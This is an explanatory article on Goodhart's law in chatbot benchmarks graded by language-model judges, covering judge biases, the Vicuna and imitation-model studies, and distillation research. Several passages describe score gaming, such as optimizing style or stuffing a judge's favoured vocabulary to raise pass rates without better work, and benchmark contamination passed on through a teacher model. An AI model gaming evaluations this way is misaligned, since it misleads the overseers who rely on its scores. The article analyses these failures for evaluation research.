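# Goodhart's law in chatbot comparisons graded by language models

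## How a language model grades chatbots

A chatbot is a language model trained to answer people's requests in conversation. Since 2023, developers and researchers have often compared chatbots by giving them the same questions and asking a strong language model, called the judge, to grade the answers. Any number calculated from the judge's verdicts is a judged score. A judged score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure, called the target quality. The target quality is usually whether an answer is correct or whether it helps the person who asked.

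Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The judged score becomes a target when a developer uses it to choose which version of a model to publish, or trains a model to raise it. How far the score can then drift from the quality it is meant to measure depends a good deal on how the grading works.

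### Why not use rules, or people?

A program can grade a multiple-choice test by comparing the chosen letters with a key, but much of what people ask chatbots has no key. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) published the first systematic study of grading by language models, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They thought it extremely hard to write rules that could assess open-ended answers. They also ruled out the older automatic metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference text. Two good travel posts about Hawaii may share very few, and Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that it isn't easy to collect enough reference texts to cover every valid answer.

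Tests with an answer key also miss differences that are obvious to users. Alpaca-13B is Meta's LLaMA-13B, which had no training in conversation, after some training on instructions. Zheng and colleagues report nearly the same scores for the two on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects: 47.0 for LLaMA and 48.1 for Alpaca. When GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, graded their answers to open questions out of ten, LLaMA averaged 2.61 and Alpaca 4.53.

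Human raters can grade open-ended answers, but they are slow and expensive. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a software vendor's glossary page, reproduces a cost table for one benchmark in which 1,000 ratings by crowd workers cost $300 and took about ten hours. GPT-4 produced the same number for $13.60 in 24 minutes. Those are early prices, but *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) still puts the difference at orders of magnitude. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80 per cent of the time, and on that basis proposed it as a substitute for them.

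### Three ways to ask for a grade

Suppose someone asks two chatbots, "A jacket costs £80 after a 20 per cent discount. What did it cost before, and how do I work that out?" One replies in two sentences that £80 is 80 per cent of the old price, so the old price was £80 ÷ 0.8 = £100. The other writes four friendly paragraphs, adds 20 per cent of £80 to £80 to get £96, and ends with tips for spotting fake sales.

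In **pairwise comparison**, the judge receives the question and both answers, labelled A and B. The standard prompt from Zheng and colleagues instructs it to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, write a short explanation, and then output A, B or a tie in a fixed format that a program can read. Suppose a short answer is correct and a long one contains an arithmetic error. A judge that checks the arithmetic will pick the short answer, but one that doesn't could easily pick the long one, since accuracy is only one of the six criteria and the long answer does well on several of the others.

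In **single-answer grading**, the judge receives one answer at a time and gives it a mark from 1 to 10. The £100 answer might get an 8 and the £96 answer a 7, or the other way round. This method requires much less grading when there are many models to compare. Twenty models need twenty sets of marks, whereas comparing every pair takes 190 match-ups. However, single marks can miss small differences between answers, and they tend to shift more than pairwise verdicts when a different model is used as the judge.

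Individual marks and pairwise verdicts don't always agree. According to *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey by Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), an answer marked 5 will not reliably beat one marked 4 when the judge sees them side by side. Pairwise verdicts can also form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

**Reference-guided grading** gives the judge a reference answer to grade against. It works with either of the other formats. In the jacket example, the prompt would include a worked solution ending in £100 and an instruction to compare each answer with it before giving a verdict. The £96 answer would then contradict the solution in the prompt.

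Zheng and colleagues tried this on ten mathematics questions, each judged in both orders. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 gradings. That fell to 6 when it was told to solve the problem first, and to 3 when it was given a reference answer. GPT-4 had written those reference answers itself in a separate call, so it could solve at least some of the problems when it saw them alone, but went wrong when it also saw the chatbots' mistaken working. The test is tiny and the judge is now old, but the result suggests that a model's ability to answer a question doesn't guarantee that it can grade the answers. The remedy also needs a question with a right answer, which the travel post doesn't have.

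### From verdicts to a ranking

The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers a model's answer to a comparison model's answer. Ties usually count as half a win, as in the formula that *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) uses:

win rate = 100 × (W + 0.5T) / N

where W is the number of wins, T the number of ties and N the number of prompts. A model with 240 wins, 60 ties and 200 losses on 500 prompts has a win rate of 54 per cent. A model that ties with itself on every prompt gets 50. The number only means something relative to a particular comparison model, set of prompts and judge.

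If every model faces the same comparison model, sorting by win rate gives the ranking. If the models have met in all sorts of pairings, evaluators usually fit a Bradley-Terry model. This gives each model i a strength s<sub>i</sub> and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(s<sub>i</sub> − s<sub>j</sub>)</sup>)

The fit finds the strengths that make the recorded verdicts most probable. Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same curve but scale it so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. In LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), for example, GPT-4 had a rating of 1227 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 1130. This 97-point lead implies that GPT-4 would win about 64 per cent of their decided match-ups. Because each model has only one strength, the fit cannot represent circular verdicts, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and averages over them instead.

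### Position bias

Judges often favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. To measure this, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which gave pairs of very similar answers. They then showed each pair to three judges in both orders, with a prompt that told the judges to avoid position bias. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65 per cent of cases and favoured whichever answer came first in 30 per cent. Anthropic's Claude-v1 was consistent in 23.8 per cent and favoured the first answer in 75 per cent.

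The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers, and to record a win only if the same answer wins both times. If the judge picks the same position both times, the result is a tie. Asking once per prompt, with the answers in random order, requires half as many calls. The bias should then roughly cancel over many prompts, though the order may still decide any single verdict.

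The order of the answers still sways newer judges, though not always in the same direction. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, made four judges choose between summaries of 200 news articles. Swapping the order flipped between 24 and 53 per cent of the choices, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. The judges mostly favoured the summary next to the article, so moving the article could reverse the bias. The summaries being compared were nearly equal in length and very similar in content, so the rates would presumably be lower for a good answer against a bad one. Letting the judge answer "Equal" and making it reflect on each criterion separately cut the disagreement between orders by 44 to 65 per cent, though a more consistent judge isn't necessarily right more often.

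*BayesJudge* (2026) found almost no position bias in DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a very strong bias towards the second answer in Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku's verdict depended on the order for 908 pairs of summaries. It chose the second slot in both orders for 794 of those pairs, and the first slot in both orders for one. Human voters can show position bias too. In May 2026 the operators of a large public voting site, described below, corrected their ratings because voters in one kind of match-up favoured the model on the left.

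A judge's verdicts can vary between identical runs, even when it sees each pair of answers in both orders. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 judge two models' answers to 500 prompts in both orders, then judge the same answers again with nothing changed. The result changed between win, tie and loss on 21.2 per cent of the prompts, but the overall score moved by only about one point because the changes went both ways and mostly cancelled out. A score over several hundred prompts can therefore be fairly steady even when many of the individual verdicts change.

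### The main benchmarks

Four benchmarks come up again and again in research on judges. Two of them have gone through versions that differ enough to matter.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Comparison model | Judge | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80 two-turn questions | none | GPT-4 | average mark out of 10 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 instructions | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | win rate |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | GPT-4 Turbo | win rate |
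| Arena-Hard v2.0 | 500 hard, 250 creative writing | o3-mini (hard), Gemini 2.0 Flash (creative) | Gemini 2.5 or GPT-4.1 | win rate |
| Chatbot Arena | whatever users type | another anonymous model | human voters | rating |

Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench in their paper. They wrote ten questions by hand in each of eight categories, such as maths, coding and roleplay, each with a follow-up. For instance, after writing a travel post, the chatbot must rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A. GPT-4 marks both answers, and the chatbot's score is the average of the 160 marks.

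AlpacaEval uses short instructions like those people typed into the public demo of Alpaca. The first version compared answers with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model, according to Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard*. In version 2.0 the judge outputs a probability that it prefers the new model's answer, and the win rate is the average of those probabilities. AlpacaEval randomises the order of the answers, and since 2024 it has also published a win rate corrected for length.

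Arena-Hard takes its prompts from real users. In *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) sorted 200,000 queries into more than 4,000 topics and had language models score the prompts on seven criteria, such as complexity and the need for technical accuracy. They kept two prompts from each of 250 high-scoring topics. The judge writes its own answer, then chooses one of five labels, from "A much better" to "B much better". It sees each pair of answers in both orders, which makes 1,000 verdicts per model at a cost of about $25. Yorke explains that in version 2.0 a strong preference counts as three wins and a slight one as one. She also notes that the documentation names Gemini 2.5 as the official judge, while the code she used defaults to GPT-4.1.

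On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, people judge the answers. A user types a question, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one. The site then reveals the models' names. It computes ratings by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the votes. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard both checked their rankings against Arena's.

All four were still in use in 2026. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists new models every few days up to late October. AlpacaEval's official leaderboard hasn't changed since December 2024, according to Klu, but researchers still run its prompts on their own models, often with a different judge. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) uses AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard v0.1 and MT-Bench, with the open model Llama 3.3 70B doing much of the judging. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) warns that its AlpacaEval numbers can't be compared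 with those on the public leaderboard or in other papers. Two win rates reported under the same benchmark name may therefore not be comparable.

The choice of benchmark can determine whether training appears to improve a model or make it worse. *LSC-DPO* (2026) retested a set of published models on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Every model scored below the one its training had started from, in contrast to the results on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, which the paper kept as its main tests.

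### Beyond leaderboards

Judges are now used for more than ranking finished chatbots. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* lists scoring variants of a model during development, filtering the answers that a model generates, and sorting documents by priority. Arena, which is known for its human votes, switched to a judge in October 2026 for one part of its leaderboard for agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). It uses the judge to determine whether a failed command was the agent's mistake.

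Judges also supply rewards in training. In mathematics or programming, a program can often check the model's answer and set the reward. No such check exists for an essay or a piece of advice, so developers use the score from a judge or a similar scoring model as the training target. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a typical set-up in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. The model in training writes eight answers to a prompt, the judge marks each from 0 to 9, and the training step makes the answers with above-average marks more likely.

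## Vicuna's 92 per cent score and the study of imitation models

In March 2023 researchers from Berkeley, Stanford and three other universities released a free chatbot, Vicuna-13B, and announced that it had reached 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality, as graded by a language model. Vicuna is an imitation model, a weaker model fine-tuned on the outputs of a stronger one. (Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples.) The team fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT, at a cost of about $300. If the score was accurate, the companies with the best models had very little that others couldn't copy cheaply.

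### The evaluation

In LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the team picked eight categories, such as roleplay, coding/maths and Fermi problems (rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities), and had GPT-4 write ten questions for each. They collected answers from five chatbots: Vicuna, ChatGPT, Google's Bard, Alpaca-13B and plain LLaMA-13B. For each question, they put Vicuna's answer and one rival's answer into a single prompt, and GPT-4 marked both out of ten for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. They added up the marks over the 80 questions, giving each chatbot in a pairing a total out of 800.

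| Opponent | Opponent's total | Vicuna's total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 | LLaMA has 74% of Vicuna's total |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 | Alpaca has 83% of Vicuna's total |
| Bard | 664 | 655.5 | Vicuna has 99% of Bard's total |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 | Vicuna has 92% of ChatGPT's total |

The 92 per cent is 638 divided by 693. LMSYS rounded it down to "90%*" in the title of its announcement, and in the note for the asterisk it called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and asked for more rigorous work. It also warned that GPT-4 wasn't very good at judging maths and code. The same marks sound less impressive when compared question by question, because GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as equal to or better than ChatGPT's on only 45 per cent of the questions, and ChatGPT won outright on the other 55 per cent.

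### Why 92 per cent is not a share of ability

Vicuna's total depended on its opponent. It got 638 points when graded beside ChatGPT and 704 beside Alpaca, presumably for the same 80 answers. This 66-point difference is larger than the 55 points that separated Vicuna from ChatGPT. GPT-4 was evidently marking each answer partly by comparison with the other. Vicuna's 704 is even higher than ChatGPT's 693, but that doesn't show that Vicuna was the better chatbot.

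The other rows of the table provide a check on the method. The arithmetic that gives Vicuna 92 per cent of ChatGPT's quality also gives LLaMA-13B 74 per cent of Vicuna's, and so 68 per cent of ChatGPT's. But LLaMA-13B was often useless as a chatbot. Zheng and colleagues print an exchange in which the user asks for three examples of how the Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life. All three of LLaMA's examples are "increasing the money supply", and two also mention the discount rate. It is hard to say what 68 per cent of ChatGPT's quality would mean for a model like this.

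A ratio makes sense when zero on the scale means none of the thing and every step is the same size. Marks out of ten, unlike weights, don't meet these conditions, since nobody has established what an answer with zero quality looks like, or that going from 3 to 4 is as big an improvement as going from 8 to 9. Vicuna averaged 7.98 marks and ChatGPT 8.66, a ratio of 92 per cent. If GPT-4 had graded the same answers on a scale where every mark was five lower, the averages would be 2.98 and 3.66. The gap between them would be the same, but the ratio would be 81 per cent.

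Easy questions make this worse, because they add the same marks to both totals. Imagine a test with 60 easy questions, on which two chatbots both average 9, and 20 hard ones, on which the stronger chatbot averages 9 and the weaker one 3. The totals are 720 and 600, so the weaker chatbot earns 83 per cent of the stronger one's marks, though it earns only 33 per cent of them on the hard questions. LMSYS complained that the best chatbots answered Alpaca's test questions so well that people struggled to tell them apart, so they asked GPT-4 for harder ones. Even so, LLaMA-13B averaged 6.4 out of 10 on these.

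The ratios clearly depend on the test as well as on the models. On MT-Bench, which much the same team published later in 2023, LLaMA-13B averaged 2.61, Vicuna-13B 6.39 and GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, 7.94. LLaMA's score fell from 74 to 41 per cent of Vicuna's, and Vicuna's from 92 to 80 per cent of ChatGPT's, even though this was a newer Vicuna trained on more conversations. MT-Bench also differs in its format and in how GPT-4 marks the answers, so difficulty may not fully explain the change.

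A single percentage, such as "90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality", also hides where the weaker model is weak. Zheng and colleagues give average win rates against the other models by category. Vicuna-13B was fairly close to GPT-3.5 in the humanities (47.5 per cent versus 53.8) but far behind in maths (18.0 versus 63.8).

### What 3,000 conversations changed

In the MT-Bench paper, Zheng and colleagues also compared scores given by a language model judge with scores on a test of knowledge. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a smaller version of LLaMA, on three selections of ShareGPT conversations, then tested each resulting model on MT-Bench and on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. The amounts of training text are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

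| Model | Fine-tuning text | MMLU | MT-Bench, marked by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | none | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| Alpaca-7B | 4.4 million tokens | 40.1 | 4.54 |
| Vicuna-7B, 3,000 selected conversations | 4.8 million | 37.3 | 5.95 |
| Vicuna-7B, first turns only | 184 million | 44.1 | 6.04 |
| Vicuna-7B, all conversations | 370 million | 47.1 | 6.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | not known | 70.0 | 7.94 |

Training on the 3,000 conversations raised the judged score from 2.74 to 5.95. GPT-3.5 scored 7.94, so this closed 3.21 marks of a 5.20-mark gap, or about 62 per cent. On MMLU the same training closed 2.1 of 34.8 points, or 6 per cent. The full set had 77 times as much text, an extra 365 million tokens. Training on it raised MMLU to 47.1, about a third of the way to GPT-3.5, but raised the judged score only to 6.00, so a developer who tracked only the judged score would have seen almost no benefit from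 the extra text.

The 62 per cent figure is only a rough guide because it treats marks out of ten as equal steps, the same assumption that made the 92 per cent figure suspect. The comparison between the three Vicunas doesn't need that assumption. Their judged scores are practically the same and their MMLU scores are ten points apart.

Alpaca-7B was trained on about as much text as the Vicuna with 3,000 conversations. It did better on MMLU, but GPT-4 scored it 1.4 marks lower. The answers in its training data averaged 65 tokens, against 343 in the 3,000 conversations, and judges often give longer answers higher scores. The 3,000 conversations also each contained at least three turns by GPT-4, so GPT-4 was grading a model trained on its own outputs. Either answer length or the use of GPT-4's outputs could account for some of the difference in scores.

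Some of the gain was more than cosmetic, though. Vicuna-7B could hold a conversation, which chatbot users need and LLaMA-7B could barely do. Training on 3,000 conversations also raised the score on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions that has an answer key, from 0.22 to 0.32, the same score as with the full set. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a small, high-quality set of conversations can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4 prefers, and that people roughly prefer too, without improving its MMLU score much. They recommended using both preference tests and tests with answer keys.

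### The Berkeley study of imitation

Two months after Vicuna came out, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested how much of a stronger model's ability another model can gain by imitating it (*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, 2023). Several of them had built an imitation model, Koala, earlier that year. They wrote that the quality of their imitation models' answers surprised them at first.

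The researchers fine-tuned three base models: GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B. The training data combined ChatGPT's answers from ShareGPT, an academic collection and public Discord channels. To see the effect of quantity, they varied the amount from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. They then showed 71 crowd workers prompts with two unlabelled answers in random order, one from ChatGPT and one from an imitation model. The workers chose the better answer or called it a tie. Each of the 255 prompts received three ratings, and the majority decided.

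The workers rated about 70 per cent of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. This figure counts ties as full successes, so it sounds better than a win rate would. If ties counted as half, the win rate could be anywhere from 35 per cent, if all of these answers were ties, to 70 per cent, if none were. The researchers also left out coding prompts because crowd workers couldn't review them reliably.

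The results were very different on tests with answer keys. Natural Questions tests knowledge of facts of the kind found in Wikipedia. LLaMA-13B answered 20 per cent of the questions correctly before training on ChatGPT's conversations and 15 per cent afterwards. The 7B model fell from 17 per cent to 10. ChatGPT scored 31 per cent. On MMLU and on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, imitation training either failed to improve scores or lowered them, and adding more data didn't help.

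To find out what the crowd workers had been responding to, Gudibande and colleagues measured how closely the answers resembled ChatGPT's. They also had ChatGPT answer the same prompts a second time to give a rough upper limit on the resemblance, shown in the last column of the table below.

| Similarity to a ChatGPT answer | LLaMA | 20M tokens | 150M tokens | ChatGPT again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
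| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Has a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Overlap in words | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

After training on 150 million tokens, an imitation model gave answers that looked nearly as much like ChatGPT's as a second attempt by ChatGPT would. Most of the increase in similarity came within the first 20 million tokens. The paper illustrates this with a question about how one reinforcement learning method improves on an older one. ChatGPT and the imitation model both give an overview, a numbered list and a closing paragraph that starts with "Overall". ChatGPT's answer is mostly right, while the imitation model's is completely wrong but just as confident in tone. To notice the errors, a worker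 would need to know the subject or spend a while looking it up.

GPT-4 was no better a judge than the crowd workers. Gudibande and colleagues tested it on the same 255 prompts, using the Vicuna evaluation's procedure. It favoured ChatGPT slightly more than the crowd did, but its ratings followed the same trends, staying fairly flat as the imitation data increased and rising as the base model got bigger. A model's agreement with human raters therefore doesn't show that its ratings are accurate.

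### Objections to the study

Imitation did work when the training data matched the test. The researchers had ChatGPT generate 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions and trained LLaMA models on them. The 13B model's score rose from 20 to 27, not far below ChatGPT's 31, and the 7B model's rose from 17 to 22. These 6,000 examples helped more on this test than 150 million tokens of general conversation.

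Format may explain some of this. The test requires an exact match, so a correct answer inside a friendly sentence can count as wrong. Training on conversations makes such sentences more likely, while training on 6,000 answers of a few words each makes them less so. The prompts included three examples of the expected format, which should have limited the effect, but both the fall to 15 and the rise to 27 may overstate the change in the model's factual accuracy.

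The Berkeley group's MMLU results also conflict with those in the MT-Bench paper, although both groups fine-tuned LLaMA largely on conversations from the same website. Zheng and colleagues saw MMLU scores rise steadily with more data, while the Berkeley group saw no rise. Zheng and colleagues made three passes over up to 370 million tokens. The Berkeley group made one pass over up to 150 million, with a learning rate (roughly, the size of each adjustment to the model) a hundred times higher. Large adjustments can damage what a model already knows, so part of the decline may have come from the training recipe rather than from imitation itself.

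The researchers listed some weaknesses in their study. ChatGPT's training data might have included some of the test questions, which would inflate the gap. They had also tried only simple ways of collecting data, and had trained the models only directly on ChatGPT's outputs, although ChatGPT could also be used to provide feedback.

The study's most practical finding was that a better base model helped much more than additional imitation data. Going from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters raised test accuracy and the grades from crowd workers and GPT-4. This is a point in favour of judged scores, since they rose with ability, but they also responded to style, which was much easier to change.

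The conference version of *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) is milder than the preprint, whose abstract called imitation "a false promise". It accepts that imitation is useful for teaching a model to follow instructions and avoid toxic outputs, but finds that it falls short in many other ways. It also adds tests on school-level maths problems, where imitation again didn't help, and news summaries, where it did. On a measure of word overlap with reference summaries, LLaMA-13B scored 27.3 before imitation training, 30.7 after training on general conversations and 33.6 after training on ChatGPT's summaries. ChatGPT scored 39.9.

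### When imitation transfers ability

The claim that imitation copies style and not ability no longer holds as a general rule. Since 2025 there has been good evidence that training on a stronger model's outputs can make a weaker model better at maths, programming and other tasks that a program can check. A narrower version of the 2023 conclusion still looks right on most of this evidence: training on a modest number of general chat answers won't add much knowledge that the answers don't contain, and a high score from a judge afterwards doesn't show that it did.

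Researchers usually call this kind of training distillation. A teacher model produces examples, and a student model learns from them. In 2023, imitation models were trained mostly on finished answers. The main change since then is the addition of reasoning traces, the working that a teacher writes out before its final answer, including its checks and false starts.

The Chinese company DeepSeek did the most to popularise the method. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, reported that small models trained on the outputs of its reasoning model, R1, surpassed the ordinary chat versions of the same models. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) describes fine-tuning the open model Qwen2.5-32B on R1's solutions to just 920 old problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for schools. This could beat applying reinforcement learning to the same model, which means rewarding it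 for correct answers to problems it tries itself. Reinforcement learning usually needs far more data and computing power.

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, tested whether a teacher model's worked solutions matter. They started with a maths model with 1.5 billion parameters that scored 62.6 per cent on a test of 500 problems. Training it on its own correct solutions to other problems raised its score to 63.4. They then trained the original model on solutions from a version that reinforcement learning had improved to 74.8 per cent, and it reached 74.2. The test problems weren't in the training data, and answers were marked against an answer key, so a judge's taste can't explain the gain.

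The same paper distinguishes between accuracy, the chance of a correct answer in one try, and capability, which is whether a correct answer turns up at all in many tries. If a model solves a problem with probability p in one try, it solves it at least once in k tries with probability

1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

A model that solves a problem once in 200 tries will almost always fail it in ordinary use, but it has a 72 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. So a student can become much more accurate by getting more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally, without being able to solve any new ones.

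Kim and colleagues found both outcomes. They trained one student only on problems that its base model had solved at least once in 256 tries, using worked solutions from a stronger model. Its accuracy on the 500 problems rose from about 60 to 68 per cent, but its advantage over the base model disappeared as the number of tries increased. Of 18 hard problems that the base model had solved between one and four times in 256 tries, the student no longer solved seven at all. DeepSeek's own student of the same size, trained on up to 800,000 of R1's responses, did solve problems that its base model had not. On the 2025 AIME, it solved 70.0 per cent of the problems at least once in 256 tries, against 56.7 per cent for the base model, which did no better with 512 tries.

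They concluded that distillation increases capability only when it brings new knowledge. This seems plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of new knowledge very well. DeepSeek's student had a different teacher and at least 25 times as many examples. An AIME year also has only 30 problems, so the difference between 70.0 and 56.7 per cent is four problems. All the models were small, and all the tests were in maths.

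Another approach is to trace a student's sentences back to the teacher. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, had three distilled models solve new maths and science problems. They calculated how probable each sentence was under the teacher, the student before training and the student after training. A sentence that the teacher was much more likely to write than the original student probably came from the teacher. Such sentences appeared in the answers to these new problems, especially near the start, where the model analyses the question and plans its approach. They were also correlated with correct answers, though they may not have caused them. Many other sentences were about equally likely under the teacher and the original student, and became more likely after training. In the smaller students, these were more common in wrong answers, so distillation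 can also strengthen unhelpful tendencies the student already had.

### The choice of teacher and trace

A stronger model can be a worse teacher. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) compares many pairings of teacher and student and finds that teachers with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters often produced worse students than QwQ-32B, a much smaller model. R1 was often a poor teacher for a student with 3 billion parameters. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) argues that a correct trace can still be unsuitable for a particular student. It proposes giving the student the beginning of a trace and checking how often the student can finish the problem from there.

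The way a reasoning trace is written can greatly affect how well a student model learns from it. In an experiment from *TraceForge* (2026), two students learned from the same answers by a strong teacher, GPT-6.1-SOL, but different systems had written the reasoning. The student whose traces were in the style of its own model family scored 59.15 and 60.05 on two programming tests, while the other scored 3.66 and 6.61. Scores that low suggest that the training did harm. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) describes a similar earlier result, in which a dataset with one consistent style of response improved a student more than the original data with a stronger model's complex reasoning.

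These experiments complicate the contrast between style and content in the 2023 debate, where style was something that impressed raters without improving the answers. In the experiments, the style of the training text changes how many programs pass their tests, and no rater is involved. What a student model copies from the surface of its teacher's text can therefore be useful.

Leaving the traces out usually makes the student worse, but the effect depends on the test. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) trains a student to carry out tasks on websites. The student succeeded on 41.5 per cent of tasks when its training data included the teacher's full reasoning, and on 33.6 per cent when the data included none. When each piece of reasoning was cut off after 250 characters, success fell to 26.8 per cent, perhaps because the student learned to stop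 reasoning partway through. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), four students learned to answer questions that require several facts. For all four, training on answers alone gave better results on the question set that the examples came from, but training on the original traces gave better results on a different set. A developer who tested only on the first set would have chosen to train on answers alone, the method that transferred less well.

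A similar trade-off may exist between performance on one try and over many. *Learning What to Imitate* (2026) reports that a 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 11.1 per cent on AIME problems after training on its own solutions and 8.7 per cent after training on a teacher's. Over 64 tries, the teacher's solutions gave the better result, 46.7 per cent against 41.7. That 5-point difference is weak evidence because it is about the size of the variation between training runs.

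Most of these successes are compatible with the Berkeley group's findings. The researchers had predicted that broad imitation would need far larger and more varied datasets, and 800,000 responses from R1 is a lot more than they had. They had found that imitation works when the examples resemble the test, and students that learn from worked maths solutions are mostly tested on maths. They had also argued for better base models, and the base models of 2025 were much better than LLaMA. They didn't anticipate how much a student with a good base model could gain from a few hundred examples that included the reasoning.

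### Answer keys can mislead too

A higher score on a test with an answer key doesn't prove new ability either. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained teacher models on questions from GPQA, a hard science exam, including questions they later used as the test. They then trained student models on the teachers' responses to unrelated prompts. The students' average score rose from 26.3 to 31.1 per cent, although they had not been trained on any exam questions. When the researchers used a teacher that had not been trained on the exam for one of these students, the gain disappeared.

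Training only on sequences of numbers from the teacher also seemed to work, with an average gain of 3.2 points. That result is less certain, because in the one student with a comparison, an uncontaminated teacher produced more than half of the gain, and the rest was about three questions out of 198. But the result with ordinary text is still a problem for anyone who checks an imitation model on a public benchmark. The leak is in the teacher, so searching the student's training data for exam questions would find nothing.

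### High ability with a low judged score

Vicuna's judged score was high relative to its ability. A model's score can also be low relative to its ability, and *DeepSeek-R1* provides an example. R1-Zero, an early version of R1, learned only by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It solved 77.9 per cent of AIME problems, while DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, V3, solved 39.2 per cent. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with the correction for length, R1-Zero's win rate was 24.7 per cent and V3's was 70.0 per cent.

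R1-Zero's low win rate was partly justified. Its text was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and it scored 46.6 on a test of following precise instructions, against V3's 86.1. DeepSeek then built the final R1 with extra training on readable, conversational examples and on human-style preferences. V3 produced the preference data by comparing pairs of answers in Arena-Hard's prompt format, so a judge's verdicts became part of the training target. R1's win rate on AlpacaEval was 87.6 per cent, 63 points above R1-Zero's, while its AIME score was 79.8, two points above R1-Zero's.

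## Goodhart's law applied to judged scores

As R1 and Vicuna show, training can raise a judged score much more than it raises results on tests with answer keys. An argument with three premises explains how this can happen:

1. The judged score is not the target quality, although the two usually rise together.
2. Some features that raise the score are cheaper to change than quality.
3. Developers select or train models on the score.

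If all three hold, developers will tend to make the easiest changes first, and a weaker model can match a stronger model's judged score while its quality is still lower. A better base model also raises the judged score, so a rise can reflect better quality.

### Objections to the premises

Human ratings and exams are arguably proxies too, since nobody can observe quality directly. When the target is simply what people prefer, a judge that agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other may give verdicts as close to quality as anyone can get. The argument is weaker when the target is correctness, which someone can check without asking for an opinion. In the Berkeley study of imitation, the crowd workers and GPT-4 made much the same mistakes.

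Style can be part of quality. A well-organised answer is easier to use, and R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese was a real fault. The second premise survives this objection because the argument requires only that some features raise the score more than they help the reader. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports an example from automated tuning of prompts for legal and compliance reviews. Stuffing explanations with the judge's favoured vocabulary raised the pass rate for reasoning from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the system got no better at finding defects. Wahi concludes that under enough pressure, a learnable signal that is "cheaper to satisfy than the true objective" tends to be satisfied instead.

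As for the third premise, developers run maths and programming tests as well as looking at judged scores, and they lose customers if their models get worse. These checks limit the damage, but mainly for the abilities they measure, and many uses of chatbots have no such test. The pressure can also be unintentional. A team that trains 20 versions of a model and publishes the one with the best win rate is optimising for the judge, even if nobody on the team has thought about which answers the judge scores highly.

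### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a measure can fail when people optimize for it. In the paper's scenario, a regulator has a goal but can see only a metric, so the regulator keeps whatever scores above a threshold. With chatbots, the regulator might be a developer choosing between versions of a model, or the operator of a leaderboard.

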